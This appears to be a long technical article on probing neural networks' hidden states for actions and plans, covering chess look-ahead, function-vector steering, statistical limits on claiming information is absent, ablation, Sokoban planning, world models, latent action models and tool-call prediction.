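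The probe predicted the player's best next move after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy. To find positions where the network was likely to look ahead, the researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and dropped those that a weaker version of the network could solve and those that the full network got wrong. This left 22,500 puzzles, so the result doesn't describe ordinary play. The labels came from the optimal line of play, not from moves that the network went on to make.

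Jenner and colleagues also tested whether the network used information about the future move. They replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered board. At layer 10, doing this on the future move's landing square lowered the log-odds of the correct immediate move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Doing the same on the most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the immediate move's landing square, lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

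The probe's success shows that the future move can be decoded using products of activations. A linear probe with the same inputs and tuning would have to fail to show that the products are necessary. A later paper, *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025), probed for moves further ahead. Accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh move (counting both players' moves), though still above that of a probe on a random network. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the tests on puzzles where, it argues, the network's learned preferences override its look-ahead. A network may therefore represent a good future move and still play something else.

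### Function vectors and a ladder with a missing rung

*Steerable but Not Decodable* applies a series of decoders to language models. It tests 12 tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a word's first letter, on 6 models (base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Gemma and Mistral), for a total of 72 combinations. For each combination, it computes a function vector, which is the average activation on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. It then adds multiples of this vector to the model's state at the last token and checks whether the model gives the right answer.

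The study first tried to decode the answer from the unsteered state with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to an earlier state and needs no training. A decoder counted as successful if, at its best layer, the correct token was among its ten highest-scoring tokens in more than 10% of cases. Steering counted as successful if it produced the right answer in more than 10% of cases. Both methods succeeded in 58 combinations, only steering in 10, only the logit lens in 3, and neither in 1.

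The study tried two further decoders. A tuned lens rescales and shifts each activation before applying the output layer. In a separate analysis that counted 14 steerable but unreadable combinations, it opened only one. A neural network with 1,024 hidden units then opened 5 of the original 10. Each network had a control trained on randomly reassigned answers, and the real network had to lead it by at least 0.05:

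| Model and task | Logit lens | Neural network | Control | Steering | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Base, capital | 0.056 | 0.396 | 0.125 | 0.88 | Opened |
| Llama Base, category of a thing | 0.023 | 0.441 | 0.184 | 0.40 | Opened |
| Llama Instruct, first letter | 0.047 | 0.493 | 0.309 | 0.96 | Opened |
| Gemma Instruct, first letter | 0.081 | 0.912 | 0.346 | 1.00 | Opened |
| Mistral Instruct, capital | 0.056 | 0.118 | 0.007 | 0.54 | Opened |
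| Llama Base, first letter | 0.000 | 0.331 | 0.309 | 0.46 | Unread |
| Llama Base, object's colour | 0.024 | 0.824 | 0.882 | 0.48 | Unread |
| Gemma Instruct, object's colour | 0.059 | 0.882 | 0.934 | 0.90 | Unread |
| Mistral Instruct, object's colour | 0.071 | 0.882 | 0.985 | 0.88 | Unread |
| Mistral Instruct, synonym | 0.091 | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.44 | Unread |

The control task prevented six false positives, one for object colour in each model. The networks scored between 0.82 and 0.88 on object colour, but the controls scored between 0.88 and 0.99. There are only about eight colours, so a list of ten tokens can include them all without any information about the object.

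The study concludes that the answer is held in a non-linear form in the five combinations where a higher-capacity decoder succeeded. That doesn't follow, because the study never trained a linear probe to predict the answers. The logit lens has no trained weights, and the tuned lens is trained only to match the model's final activations. A linear probe might have succeeded on the same five combinations.

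The five unread combinations are weak evidence that the information was absent. For object colour, the top-ten score is too easy to be informative. On Mistral Instruct the control reached 0.985, so even a perfect decoder couldn't have beaten it by 0.05. Four of the six models scored exactly 0.882, or 15 of the 17 test objects, as if their decoder networks had all made the same fixed guess. For first letters on Llama Base, a decoder that always listed the ten most common letters should be right for at least 38% of words, because there are only 26 letters. The network scored 33%, so it probably fitted badly.

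The synonym result has a different problem. The correct answers had mostly never appeared as training labels, because the study tested each network on words it hadn't seen in training, and most words have their own synonyms. A network trained from scratch has almost no way to rank such a token highly, whereas the logit lens can because it uses the model's output layer, which already covers the whole vocabulary. This probably explains why the neural network scored 0.000 on past tenses in Mistral Base and 0.000 on capitals in Gemma Base, while the logit lens scored 1.000 and 0.933. The neural network's successes on capitals may come largely from names that begin with the same token, such as San José and San Salvador.

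The networks were also trained for only 30 updates, since the study ran 30 passes with all the data in a single batch. The study reports that every network converged, but it checked only that the losses were finite. On Llama Base, the median final training loss was still 2.4.

### Was the answer there before steering?

Successful steering does not prove that the unsteered state already contained the answer. Suppose a network is built so that an earlier token's state holds two random bits, and the last token's state holds only a switch, which is normally 0. If the switch is 1, a later layer fetches the two bits and outputs their exclusive-or, which is the correct answer. Adding 1 to the last token's state therefore makes the network answer correctly every time. But before steering, that state is the same for every input, so it has no mutual information with the answer, and no decoder of any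 size could read the answer from it.

Successful steering does support a weaker conclusion. The study added the same vector for every country, so the information about which capital to name must have come from the model's weights and the unsteered activations at one or more token positions. This is unsurprising, since the prompt names the country. Successful steering doesn't show that the model had already computed the capital, or that the last token's state contained it.

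The study also applied the logit lens after steering. On Mistral Instruct, the score for object colour rose from 0.012 to 0.918. This would happen if steering caused later layers to produce the answer, but it could also happen if the vector promoted colour words in general, which would put most colours in the top ten. On Llama Base, the score for capitals did not exceed 0.078 at any layer, although steering produced the right capital up to 88% of the time. The study suggests that the vector redirects the model's processing in ways that the output layer can't decode.

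A simpler possibility is that the two methods were scored on different tokens. At the last layer, the logit lens should closely match the model's own prediction of the next token. The study counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, so the model may often have produced another token before the capital. The study may also have checked the lens for the wrong version of the capital's name, such as one without the space that normally precedes a word. Scoring both methods on the same generated token would test these explanations and show how many of the ten combinations were really unreadable.

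## When it is justified to say the information is absent

A researcher may try every decoder from linear probes to large neural networks and still fail to predict the action. As with the cross-entropy bound described earlier, a success would set a lower limit on the mutual information, but a failure sets no upper limit. For accuracy, the lower limit comes from Fano's inequality. If a decoder chooses among $K$ equally common actions and is wrong with probability $e$, then

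$$I(a;h) \ge \log_2 K - \mathrm{Ent}(e) - e\log_2(K-1),$$

where $\mathrm{Ent}(e)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability $e$. With four actions, 80% accuracy guarantees at least 0.96 bits. An accuracy of 25% guarantees nothing.

### Why failure sets no upper limit

Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996), prove that any decoder can fail badly even if the answer is fully determined. In terms of actions, suppose that the hidden state takes one of $K$ equally likely values, and that a fixed table, filled in by coin tosses, gives the action for each value. The state then determines the action, and the mutual information is 1 bit. But $n$ training steps reveal only the table entries that they happen to visit, and on all other values a decoder can only guess. Averaged over all tables, its error rate is at least

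$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{K}\right)^n.$$

With a million values and 20,000 training steps, no method averages better than 51% accuracy.

Devroye and colleagues show that trying to estimate the best possible accuracy without finding the decoder that achieves it also fails. Suppose one agent looks up its action in such a table and another tosses a fresh coin at every step. The lowest possible error rate is 0% for the table and 50% for the coin. If no state occurs twice in the data, nothing in the data distinguishes the two agents, so an estimate that is close for one must be far off for the other, and its average error over the two is at least 25 percentage points. With a trillion possible states, only about one in 5,000 datasets of 20,000 steps contains a repeat, and vectors of hundreds of real numbers may never repeat.

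That argument allows a different bad case for each dataset size. Antos, Devroye and Györfi (1999), in *Lower bounds for Bayes error estimation*, proved that a single distribution can be bad for infinitely many sizes. Take any procedure for estimating the lowest possible error rate, and any sequence of positive numbers $a_n$ that shrinks to zero, however slowly. For some distribution of states and labels, the procedure's expected error is at least $a_n$ for infinitely many sample sizes $n$. Some procedures do converge to the right answer for every distribution, but none does so at a guaranteed rate, so the researcher can't know that a given dataset is large enough.

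A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how each action's probability varies with the state, and Devroye and colleagues point out that data alone can't confirm such an assumption. *The estimation problem of minimum mean squared error* (Devroye, Schäfer and colleagues, 2003) reports the same limit for continuous actions. It then discusses two estimators for the case where the best prediction changes at a bounded rate as the input changes.

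These are worst cases. A trained network is unlikely to store an action in a table of a million coin tosses, because its own later layers could hardly decode it. But a researcher who rules out the possibility for that reason is making an assumption about how networks encode information, which the probe scores don't test.

### What statistics can establish

Suppose four actions are equally common and a probe is right on 208 of 800 independent test steps, or 26%. The 95% interval for its true accuracy is about 23% to 29%. The score isn't significantly different from the 25% expected by chance, but that alone is weak evidence that the information is absent. A score of 13 out of 50 is also 26% and not significantly different from chance, but its interval is 16% to 40%.

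An equivalence test is more informative. Before seeing the result, the researcher chooses the smallest advantage that would matter, say five points. The two hypotheses to reject are then that the true accuracy is 30% or more and that it is 20% or less. A result of 208 correct out of 800 rejects both (the p-value for the upper one is about 0.007). The lower limit matters because a score far below chance can indicate information held in combinations of features. With a three-point margin, the same result does not reject the upper hypothesis (the p-value is about 0.10). If the probe truly has no advantage, the researcher needs about 500 independent test steps for an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point advantage, and about 3,000 for a two-point one. Correlated steps from the same episodes raise these numbers. The researcher should also set a margin for log-loss.

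So far this limits the advantage of one fitted probe. It can be extended to a fixed list of $N$ decoders with a bound that Devroye and colleagues derive from Hoeffding's inequality. On $m$ independent test steps, the probability that any of the $N$ measured accuracies is off by more than $\epsilon$ is at most

$$2N e^{-2m\epsilon^2}.$$

With 800 test steps and 95% confidence, $\epsilon$ is 4.8 points for one decoder and 7.5 points for 200. A linear probe with 192 features and four actions has 772 weights of 32 bits each, so covering every such probe with a margin of five points requires 3.4 million test steps under this bound. Sharper bounds require fewer, but the researcher would still have to find the linear probe that is most accurate on those steps, which is NP-hard in general. No number of steps covers every decoder, because of the table of coin tosses.

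A null result can be evidence of absence, and its strength depends on how likely the probe was to detect the information if it was present. Suppose presence and absence seemed equally likely beforehand, and the probe gives a false positive 5% of the time. If the probe detects information that is present 80% of the time, a null result raises the probability of absence from 50% to 83%, but if it does so only 10% of the time, the probability rises to just 51%. Researchers can measure this detection rate for linear encodings by planting signals, but nobody knows it for all the encodings a network might use.

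### Grounds that don't depend on a decoder

Some arguments for absence come from how the network computes its state. In most language models that generate text, the state at one token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so a later action can't affect it. The state can still contain information about that action if the two share a cause, such as the network's tendency to favour some actions, so the researcher has to rule out shared causes before claiming that the state contains no information at all about the action. The code can also pass information along paths that a diagram of the network doesn't show. For example, batch normalisation in training mode mixes information between the examples in a batch.

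*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* includes an argument of this kind. One of its probes' targets is the best chance of success that a solution has at the current step or any later one. The later values depend on text the model hasn't yet generated, but the hidden state depends only on the text so far. If that text leaves the target uncertain, no decoder can recover it exactly, though one might still predict it on average. The study didn't measure this uncertainty, so it doesn't use the argument to explain its probes' failures.

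In a simulator, the researcher can test directly whether the action affects the hidden state. They save the environment, the network and the random seeds after some history, take each action in turn from that saved point, and compare the resulting hidden states. If the states are identical, they add no information about the action beyond what can be inferred from the history. The history alone may predict the action well, because a deterministic agent always does the same thing in the same situation. Choosing the action with a random number generator that ignores the history removes this dependence. If the hidden states are then identical after every action for every history, the mutual information between the action and the hidden state is exactly zero.

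The test covers only the histories that the researcher tries. If 300 randomly chosen histories all give identical states, then with 95% confidence, differences occur in less than about 1% of histories. The comparison must also be exact, because a difference in the sixth decimal place could identify the action perfectly. States that are identical now may also differ later. For example, an agent that turned in the dark may learn whether it went left or right only when it reaches the next landmark.

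A collapsed representation also justifies saying the information is absent. If the network gives every input the same vector, that vector contains no information about the action. More generally, a state that takes only $M$ distinct values can't carry more than $\log_2 M$ bits. Being close to constant doesn't impose the same limit. In 32-bit arithmetic, a number that varies between 1 and 1.0001 can take more than 800 different values, enough to label any ordinary set of actions.

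Noise can make such small variations useless, but the researcher has to know how large it is. If the network adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each feature, and feature $i$ otherwise varies with standard deviation $s_i$, the state carries at most

$$\sum_i \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{s_i^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

bits. A feature whose signal is a tenth as large as the noise carries at most 0.007 bits. With 192 such features, the limit is 1.4 bits, which could be enough to distinguish two actions.

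A behavioural test gives weaker evidence that the information is absent. Suppose an agent can solve a task only by remembering its last move, its hidden state is its only memory, and it does no better than chance. The agent isn't using the information successfully, but its state may still hold it. The later layers may never have learned to read it, or may be biased towards some other move. Retraining those layers on the task would help to separate these cases, but the retrained layers would be another decoder, so their failure would also prove little.

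### Counting failed logins

In August 2026, researchers used linear probes on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to argue that information was absent. They probed for the state of a login system rather than an action, but the same reasoning would apply to an action. They wrote a program to generate about 4,000 records of an agent using a website. Three failed logins lock the account permanently, while logging out resets the count. Each session is in one of six states: logged in, locked, logged out with zero, one or two failures, or "rule broken". The text never names the state, and the third failure produces the same error message as the first two, so a reader has to count the failures.

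The model read the sessions without acting in them, and a logistic regression probe predicted the state from the model's activations after each event. At layer 18, the probe was right 88.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a classifier given only the text and 20% for always guessing the most common state. Some sets of events lead to different states depending on their order. In those cases, the probe was right 80.8% of the time, while no method that ignores order could exceed 60.4%.

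The exception was telling "two failures" from "locked". When the order of events mattered, the probe chose correctly between them only 50.8% of the time, and probes on other layers did not do meaningfully better. The researchers concluded that the network does not store the count.

These cases require the model to count only the failures since the last reset. A session with a login, a logout and then three failures is locked. If one failure comes before the login and two come after the logout, the events are the same but the count is two. The model had little need to keep this count, because nobody asked it about the account. The activations at earlier tokens still contain the individual failures, so the model might count them only when a question requires it. The study also didn't test a non-linear decoder or report how many cases the 50.8% is based on.

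Other results in the study suggest that the activations do contain relevant information. Immediately after a failed login, the probe correctly identified "two failures" 82% of the time and "locked" 59% of the time. A probe with no information about which was true would give each answer at the same rate in both cases, so its two success rates could total at most 100%, but these total 141%. The probe may have used the total number of failures in the session instead of the number since the last reset, but that total also carries information about the distinction. After five to eight uneventful turns, the score for "two failures" fell to 10%, while that for "locked" rose as high as 96%. These total barely more than 100%, so the information had become hard for this probe to decode.

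The researchers used split-half agreement to find out why the probe made mistakes. They trained two more probes on separate halves of the training data and compared their answers on the cases the original probe got wrong. If the model had stored a wrong count, both new probes should have read the same wrong answer. The two probes agreed in only 34% of these cases, which the researchers took as a sign that there was no count to read.

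Low agreement between probes counts against a clearly encoded wrong count, but it can also occur when the correct information is present and the probes have too little data. The earlier constructed example has two actions, Gaussian noise, 2,048 features and a best possible accuracy of 69%. A probe trained on 4,000 steps is right 61% of the time. Probes trained on the two halves of that data agree on about 52% of its errors, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses, even though the state contains information about the action.

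The 34% is also hard to interpret without a chance level. Two probes that chose at random between two states would agree half the time, so these probes must often have predicted other states or been biased in opposite directions. The figure also does not fit easily with the drift towards "locked". If long stretches of uneventful turns reliably push probes towards that answer, the two halves should tend to make the same mistake.

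The original probe gave its wrong answers with 79–93% confidence. A well-fitted probe that can't distinguish two states should give each a probability near one half, so this confidence suggests overfitting. Before accepting the null result, the researchers could have tried a stronger penalty, trained a probe on these two states alone, and planted a weak signal to test whether the probe could detect it. They had planned to use situations designed to make the model break a rule and test whether the probe could predict it, but they dropped the experiment. So far, the evidence shows that one linear procedure fails to make this distinction when the order of events matters.

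### Patching and ablation

Researchers can test whether a network uses information by patching its activations, which means copying them from one run into another. If two runs differ only in the agent's last action, and copying the hidden state from the first into the second makes the second behave like the first, the state carries the action in a form that later layers use, even if every probe failed. If the behaviour doesn't change, the action may be absent, but it may also reach the output by another route or make no difference to the task. Steering with an added vector is less direct evidence, since function vectors can produce an answer that the unsteered state didn't contain.

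Ablation removes part of the state instead. A common method takes the direction $w$ that a probe has learned, scaled to length 1, and replaces the state with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w.$$

Removing a probe's direction can leave the information in the hidden state, so a network may still need that information even if its performance hardly changes. Researchers often conclude that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* tested small networks trained on tasks such as parity, where the network reports whether the number of ones so far is odd or even. After removing the probe's direction, the study trained a new probe on what was left. For one network on parity, the new probe was 98.8% accurate, compared with 98.7% before the removal. In 58 of 60 networks, the score stayed within 0.02 of the original.

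Ablating the component a probe reads can leave the same information elsewhere in the state. If a state stores a value twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy, ablation leaves $(0, y)$ and a new probe can read the second. The network's performance after ablation depends on which copy its later layers use, so neither a large drop nor the absence of one proves whether the network needs the information itself.

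*Refit the Probe* removes one direction at a time, training a new probe after each removal, until no linear probe beats chance or it reaches a preset limit. On parity, probes of one type of network fell to chance after about 66 of its 128 dimensions were removed. This removed 97% of the network's advantage over guessing, while removing the same number of random directions did not reduce it. Removing a single direction on the same task reduced no network's advantage by more than 4.9%.

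In one network, erasing 23 directions at the last of four layers brought the new probe down to 51.4%, close to the chance level of 50%, but the network still solved the task as well as before. If only a normalisation step and a linear output map follow that layer, as is usual, a nearly linear rule for the answer must still have existed in the altered state, and the new probe probably missed it. The study claims only to remove what linear probes can read, and it cites work in which blocking one type of non-linear decoder didn't block another.

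Patching can also reveal what a single ablation misses. In a larger pretrained network from the study, fine-tuned on parity, patching one late layer restored 97.5% of the output difference between a normal and a corrupted input, but removing single directions there had almost no effect. *Much Easier Said Than Done* found a similar mismatch in image networks, where removing the units that linear probes ranked most important caused only small losses, and only in some cases.

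### Faces that a brain scanner couldn't identify

Researchers can rarely check a failed decoder against a better measurement of the same system. Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) did so in monkeys in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*. They trained decoders on functional MRI, which measures blood flow in small blocks of brain tissue, and on recordings from individual neurons. Both came from the face patches, areas of the macaque brain that respond to faces. According to Discover's *Single Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, the monkeys saw pictures of five men's faces.

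In every patch, both the scans and the neurons showed which way a face was turned. The scans didn't show whose face it was, although neurons in the patches towards the front of the brain represented identity very strongly. In one patch, AL, the neurons encoded both direction and identity, but only direction could be read from the scans.

Dubois and colleagues attribute this to the weak clustering of neurons that respond to the same person. Each block of tissue therefore contains a mixture of preferences that largely cancel out. Suppose a block contains 10,000 neurons, and each responds one unit more to one of two faces. The block's average responses to the two faces differ by one unit if all the neurons prefer the same face, but typically by only a hundredth of a unit if their preferences are random.

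Successfully decoding viewpoint was a weaker positive control than it would have seemed. It showed that the scanner, the data and the decoder worked, but not that they would work for a variable with a different spatial arrangement. A researcher who probes a neural network can usually avoid this problem by recording every unit. The problem still arises if the researcher averages the states over tokens or board squares, or keeps only a random subset of the features.

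### Wording a null result

*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* is a good model for reporting a failure. None of its individual probes beat a simple rule based on solution length at finding the step where a solution became unrecoverable. The paper says the tested probes don't recover this step's location, though the hidden states may still contain it. It limits the claim to the layers and positions the probes read, and adds that the best achievable score is unknown because the labels are noisy.

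The wording of a null result should get stronger only as the evidence does:

| Evidence | Justified wording |
|---|---|
| One low score | "Our linear probe did not predict the action above the baseline." |
| Successful controls and an equivalence test with a preset margin | "On these episodes, this probe's accuracy is within five points of the baseline." |
| The same, and it reliably finds planted signals of a stated strength | "We found no linear signal, and would probably have detected one of this strength in the directions we tested." |
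| Failures with several well-tuned decoders, layers and label codings | "None of the decoders we tried recovered the action at these sites. The states may still contain it." |
| Patching the whole state between runs that differ only in the action has no effect | "We found no sign that the network uses information about the action from this site in this task." |
| Identical states after every action, for a random sample of histories | "In nearly all histories, the action has no effect on this state." |
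| A constant state, or a proof that the state and the action are independent | "The state contains no information about the action." |

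## What published action probes have found

Most published action probes succeed. A score well above the baseline on new data rules out all four explanations of failure for that target and site. It doesn't show whether a decoder given only the input would have done as well, or whether the network uses the information the probe decodes. Published papers also report low scores, usually as side results, and researchers have tested these less carefully.

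### Planned moves in Sokoban

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict two properties of each square on the Sokoban board: the direction in which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which it will next push a box off the square. Each property has five possible labels, the four directions and "never", and the correct label is known only once the episode is over. The network runs three times per move, and the probes read each layer after the last run. They were trained on 3,000 episodes and tested on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels.

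For both properties, probes on the hidden state did far better than matching probes on the board at all three layers. Their scores also rose as the agent trained, so the network's architecture alone can't explain them.

The labels come from what the agent eventually did, so a correct reading can be scored as a mistake. In some levels, the decoded plan starts as an obvious route for a box, then changes to a longer one because the first is blocked. A probe that correctly reads the first plan is scored as wrong. A low score early in an episode may therefore mean that the plan changed later, not that the state lacked a plan.

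The interventions used levels with a short route and a long one. In one kind of level, the agent had to walk to the boxes, and in the other it had to push a box to a target. Bush and colleagues added the "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long one. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. They repeated this with random vectors of similar size:

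| Levels | Vectors | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route | Trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route | Random | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route | Trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route | Random | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Success rates for the random vectors varied widely between probes. For the agent's route at layer 3, the five random probes had a mean of 27.8% and a standard deviation of 37.9 points, so at least one must have succeeded in more than two thirds of the levels. Perhaps any strong disturbance on the short route can make the agent leave it. The box levels at layer 3 give a cleaner comparison, because the random vectors rarely succeeded there (4.1% on average, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points).

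Bush and colleagues also saved a checkpoint of the agent every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. For each checkpoint, they measured the probe's score and how many more levels the agent solved if it first stood still for five steps. The two were strongly correlated, but this is weak evidence that one depends on the other, since many abilities improve together during training.

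The study's one null result, for the sequence of future moves, still needs a non-linear test. The test could use a decoder that starts at the agent's square and follows the decoded directions, or one that relates one square to another, as Jenner and colleagues' bilinear probe did in chess.

### A collapsed world model that scored 0.14

Wang and colleagues trained five versions of LeWorldModel on PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block into a target pose. A planner tries out action sequences in the world model, selects those whose predicted final vectors are closest to the vector of the goal image, then samples new sequences similar to them.

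The probe was a ridge regression from two successive vectors to the action between them, which here means five consecutive two-dimensional commands. One version had no regulariser to keep the vectors spread out, and its representation collapsed:

| Version | Planning success | $R^2$, state | $R^2$, action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.3% | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Also trained to predict the action | 64.0% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
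| Four extra prediction tasks | 71.3% | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Also trained to predict the action and the action towards a goal | 92.7% | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| No regulariser | 2.0% | −6.14 | 0.14 |

Wang and colleagues interpret the last row as an outright loss of information, but its action $R^2$ is above zero on new data, which is evidence that some information is present. If an action coordinate has a normal distribution, a true score of $R^2$ means there are at least $-\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1-R^2)$ bits of information about it. That gives 0.11 bits for a score of 0.14, compared with 1.4 to 1.6 bits for the working versions. These are lower limits, so the true amounts could be closer together than the scores suggest.

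The state score of −6.14 means that the probe's squared error was about seven times that of guessing the average state. If the network had given every image the same vector, the probe would have predicted the average every time and scored about zero. So the vectors must have varied, and the fitted weights turned that variation into large errors on the test data. This can happen if the vectors vary so little that the probe needs very large weights, and a few test vectors then fall outside the usual range.

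Wang and colleagues also fitted a line through the origin relating distance from the goal in the model to distance from the goal in the simulator. Its slope was 1.93 for the original version and 0.003 for the collapsed one. The collapsed vectors were therefore about 600 times closer together, or about 25 times closer if the fit used squared distances for the model.

The probe's penalty was $\lambda = 0.0001$. Its effect depends on whether the fit added the penalty to the average error or to the total, and on whether the features were rescaled first. Wang and colleagues specify neither. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 in a working version and 1/600 in the collapsed one. With the average error and no rescaling, a feature that determined the action exactly would score only about 0.05 in the collapsed version. If its standard deviation there were 1/25 instead, it would score above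 0.99. Too strong a penalty could therefore explain the low action score but not the state score, since heavy shrinkage pulls $R^2$ towards zero and not far below it.

The 0.14 is evidence against complete absence, but it doesn't show how much information the network lost. Most of it may be gone, or it may survive in a form that this probe couldn't read. Standardising the vectors, refitting over a range of penalties and adding a non-linear decoder would help to separate these cases. The data come from expert play, in which the action can be partly predicted from the scene alone, so even the 0.14 may reflect little of what changed between the two states. A probe given only the first of the two vectors would help to test this.

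The planning results don't settle the question either. On PushT, the collapsed version succeeded 2% of the time, the same as random actions. In TwoRoom, the navigation task that Singh used, a version without the regulariser succeeded 41.3% of the time, while random actions never did. Its vectors may have kept some useful information about position. Alternatively, if all plans looked almost equally good, the planner may have averaged them and hardly moved, which could be enough when the goal is nearby.

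### Similar scores, different success

The four working versions had nearly the same action scores, although planning success ranged from 49.3% to 92.7%. A planner based on distance is sensitive to the scale of each entry in a vector, while an unpenalised linear probe is not. Suppose a vector has two entries that vary equally, the position of the block and the brightness of the background. If the brightness is multiplied by 100, the probe still recovers position equally well, but the distance to the goal now depends almost entirely on brightness, so the planner will choose bad actions.

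Wang and colleagues scored 64 random plans by their predicted and real distances from the goal, and computed the rank correlation between the two. The correlation, averaged over 30 pairs of start and goal, was 0.28 for the original version and between 0.41 and 0.42 for the other three. The higher correlation may explain part of the improvement in planning. But something else must account for the difference between the version trained only to predict the action, which had a correlation of 0.420 and succeeded 64.0% of the time, and the best version, which had a correlation of 0.412 and succeeded 92.7% of the time.

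Three of the four working versions had been trained to predict the action from the same two vectors the probe reads, so high scores were expected. The original version's 0.86 is more informative because it had no such training. If a network encodes position almost linearly, a probe can often read the action from the change in position, as Singh's reproduction suggested.

Each version had only one training run, and these results come after a single pass through the data. After ten passes, the best method reached 98.7%, compared with a published 96% for the original LeWorldModel. Most of the gap in success on PushT may therefore come from differences in how quickly the versions learned.

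### When a latent action leaves out the action

A latent action model learns from video without action labels. An encoder compresses the change between two frames into a short vector, and a decoder uses the first frame and this vector to predict the second frame. Researchers hope that the vector, called the latent, will correspond to the action. Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, worked out when it does in a simplified, linear version. The next observation is

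$$o' = o + Xa + \epsilon,$$

where $Xa$ is the change caused by the action and $\epsilon$ is every other change. The encoder computes $z = Co + Do'$, the decoder predicts $\hat{o}' = Ao + Bz$, and training minimises the squared error. If the changes are uncorrelated with the first observation, the error becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert (BD - I)(Xa + \epsilon)\right\rVert^2.$$

The latent has few entries, so $BD$ can preserve only a few directions. The best directions to keep are those in which the total change varies most, as in principal component analysis.

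For example, suppose an action moves a robot arm while a person walks about independently in the background. The two movements affect different pixels, with a variance of 1 for the arm and 4 for the person. If the latent is a single number, storing the arm's movement leaves an error of 4, while storing the person's leaves an error of 1. Training minimizes this error, so the latent stores the person's movement and contains no information about the action, which no decoder of any size could then recover from it. A latent with two numbers would store both movements.

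Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with eight-dimensional actions and eight outside influences. The latent stored the action first when the outside changes had half the standard deviation of the action's effects, and stored the outside changes first when they had twice the standard deviation. Adding an action-prediction task with labels for 1% of the data was enough to make the latent encode the action.

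In this simulation, a linear probe with enough data can show that the latent contains no information about the action. The actions, observations and outside changes are all Gaussian and the network is linear, so the latent and the action are jointly Gaussian, and jointly Gaussian variables are independent if they are uncorrelated. This reasoning doesn't apply to deep networks trained on real video.

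The latent may also omit the action because the first frame already predicts it. If a demonstrator always pushes right when the block is on the left, the decoder can predict the push from the first frame, and the latent doesn't need to store it. In the simulations, the latent contained less information about the action when the policy was more deterministic. A probe on the latent could then fail because the information is in the first frame instead. Giving the probe the first frame as well would restore the score, but a probe on the first frame alone might score just as high.

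A successful probe can also be mistaken for evidence that the latent encodes the action. The training error doesn't determine how much of the first frame ends up in the latent, because the decoder can compensate for any amount. A probe may then succeed by using the leaked scene to predict what the demonstrator would do. Zhang and colleagues show that a form of data augmentation prevents this leak in the linear model if the changes it makes are uncorrelated with the first observation.

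In *Latent Action Policies from Suboptimal Data*, the latent depends only on two observations, so different actions with the same outcome, such as moving up or left in a walled corner, share a latent. In a robot task, a search for short action sequences leading to each of 96 target outcomes found at least two different sequences for 95% of the targets. If an agent uses both sequences, even a perfect decoder of the latent will sometimes choose the wrong one.

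The study counted two outcomes as matching if their positions in the simulator were nearly the same. The small remaining differences could still reveal which sequence the agent used, unless the encoder discards them. Scoring a decoder on pairs of sequences with matched outcomes would show how much the ambiguity affects decoding.

This study's action probe is a small neural network, so its scores don't show whether the action is linearly decodable. The study also compared two decoders that turn latents into physical actions, measuring task success rather than decoding accuracy. With every action label available, a decoder given both the state and the latent reached 74% success on a cube-moving task, and one given only the latent reached 54%. With 5% of the labels, the decoder given both reached 55%, and the latent-only decoder reached 62%. The same reversal occurred in two other domains. A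 researcher with only the smaller set of labels might have concluded that the state added nothing, when the decoder needed more data to use it.

### Tool calls before any reasoning

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, asked whether a language model's decision to call a tool is detectable before the model starts writing out its reasoning. They tested Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B on two benchmarks of requests that may or may not require a tool. They used logistic regression on the hidden state at one layer and one position in the text to predict whether the model would go on to call a tool.

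The probe's AUROC at the last position before any reasoning exceeded 0.90 in all four combinations of model and benchmark, and 0.95 in three of them. It dropped at a point about 5% of the way through the reasoning, then rose close to 1 by the end. The probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end more than 80% of the time. When the two differed, the reasoning may have changed the decision, or the early probe may have been wrong.

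The high score at the end shows that the labels and the fitting method work, so a general failure of the experiment doesn't explain the drop. Later tokens in this type of model can still draw on the states of earlier ones, including the state where the probe succeeded, so the drop doesn't show that the model lost the information about its decision. The state at a token early in the reasoning may be the wrong place to look for it. The position "5% of the way in" also falls on a different kind of word in each example, which makes it harder for one linear rule to fit them all.

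Scores for GPT-OSS-20B, a third model, were also high at first, then lower, then high again. Its early predictions matched its final ones less often than the other two models' did.

Esakkiraja and colleagues then steered the two main models. They subtracted the average state before "no tool" decisions from the average state before "tool" decisions, and added a multiple of the difference to push the model towards a call or away from one. At the greatest strength, with reasoning switched on, this changed the following shares of 100 decisions per cell:

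| Model and benchmark | Calls prevented | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
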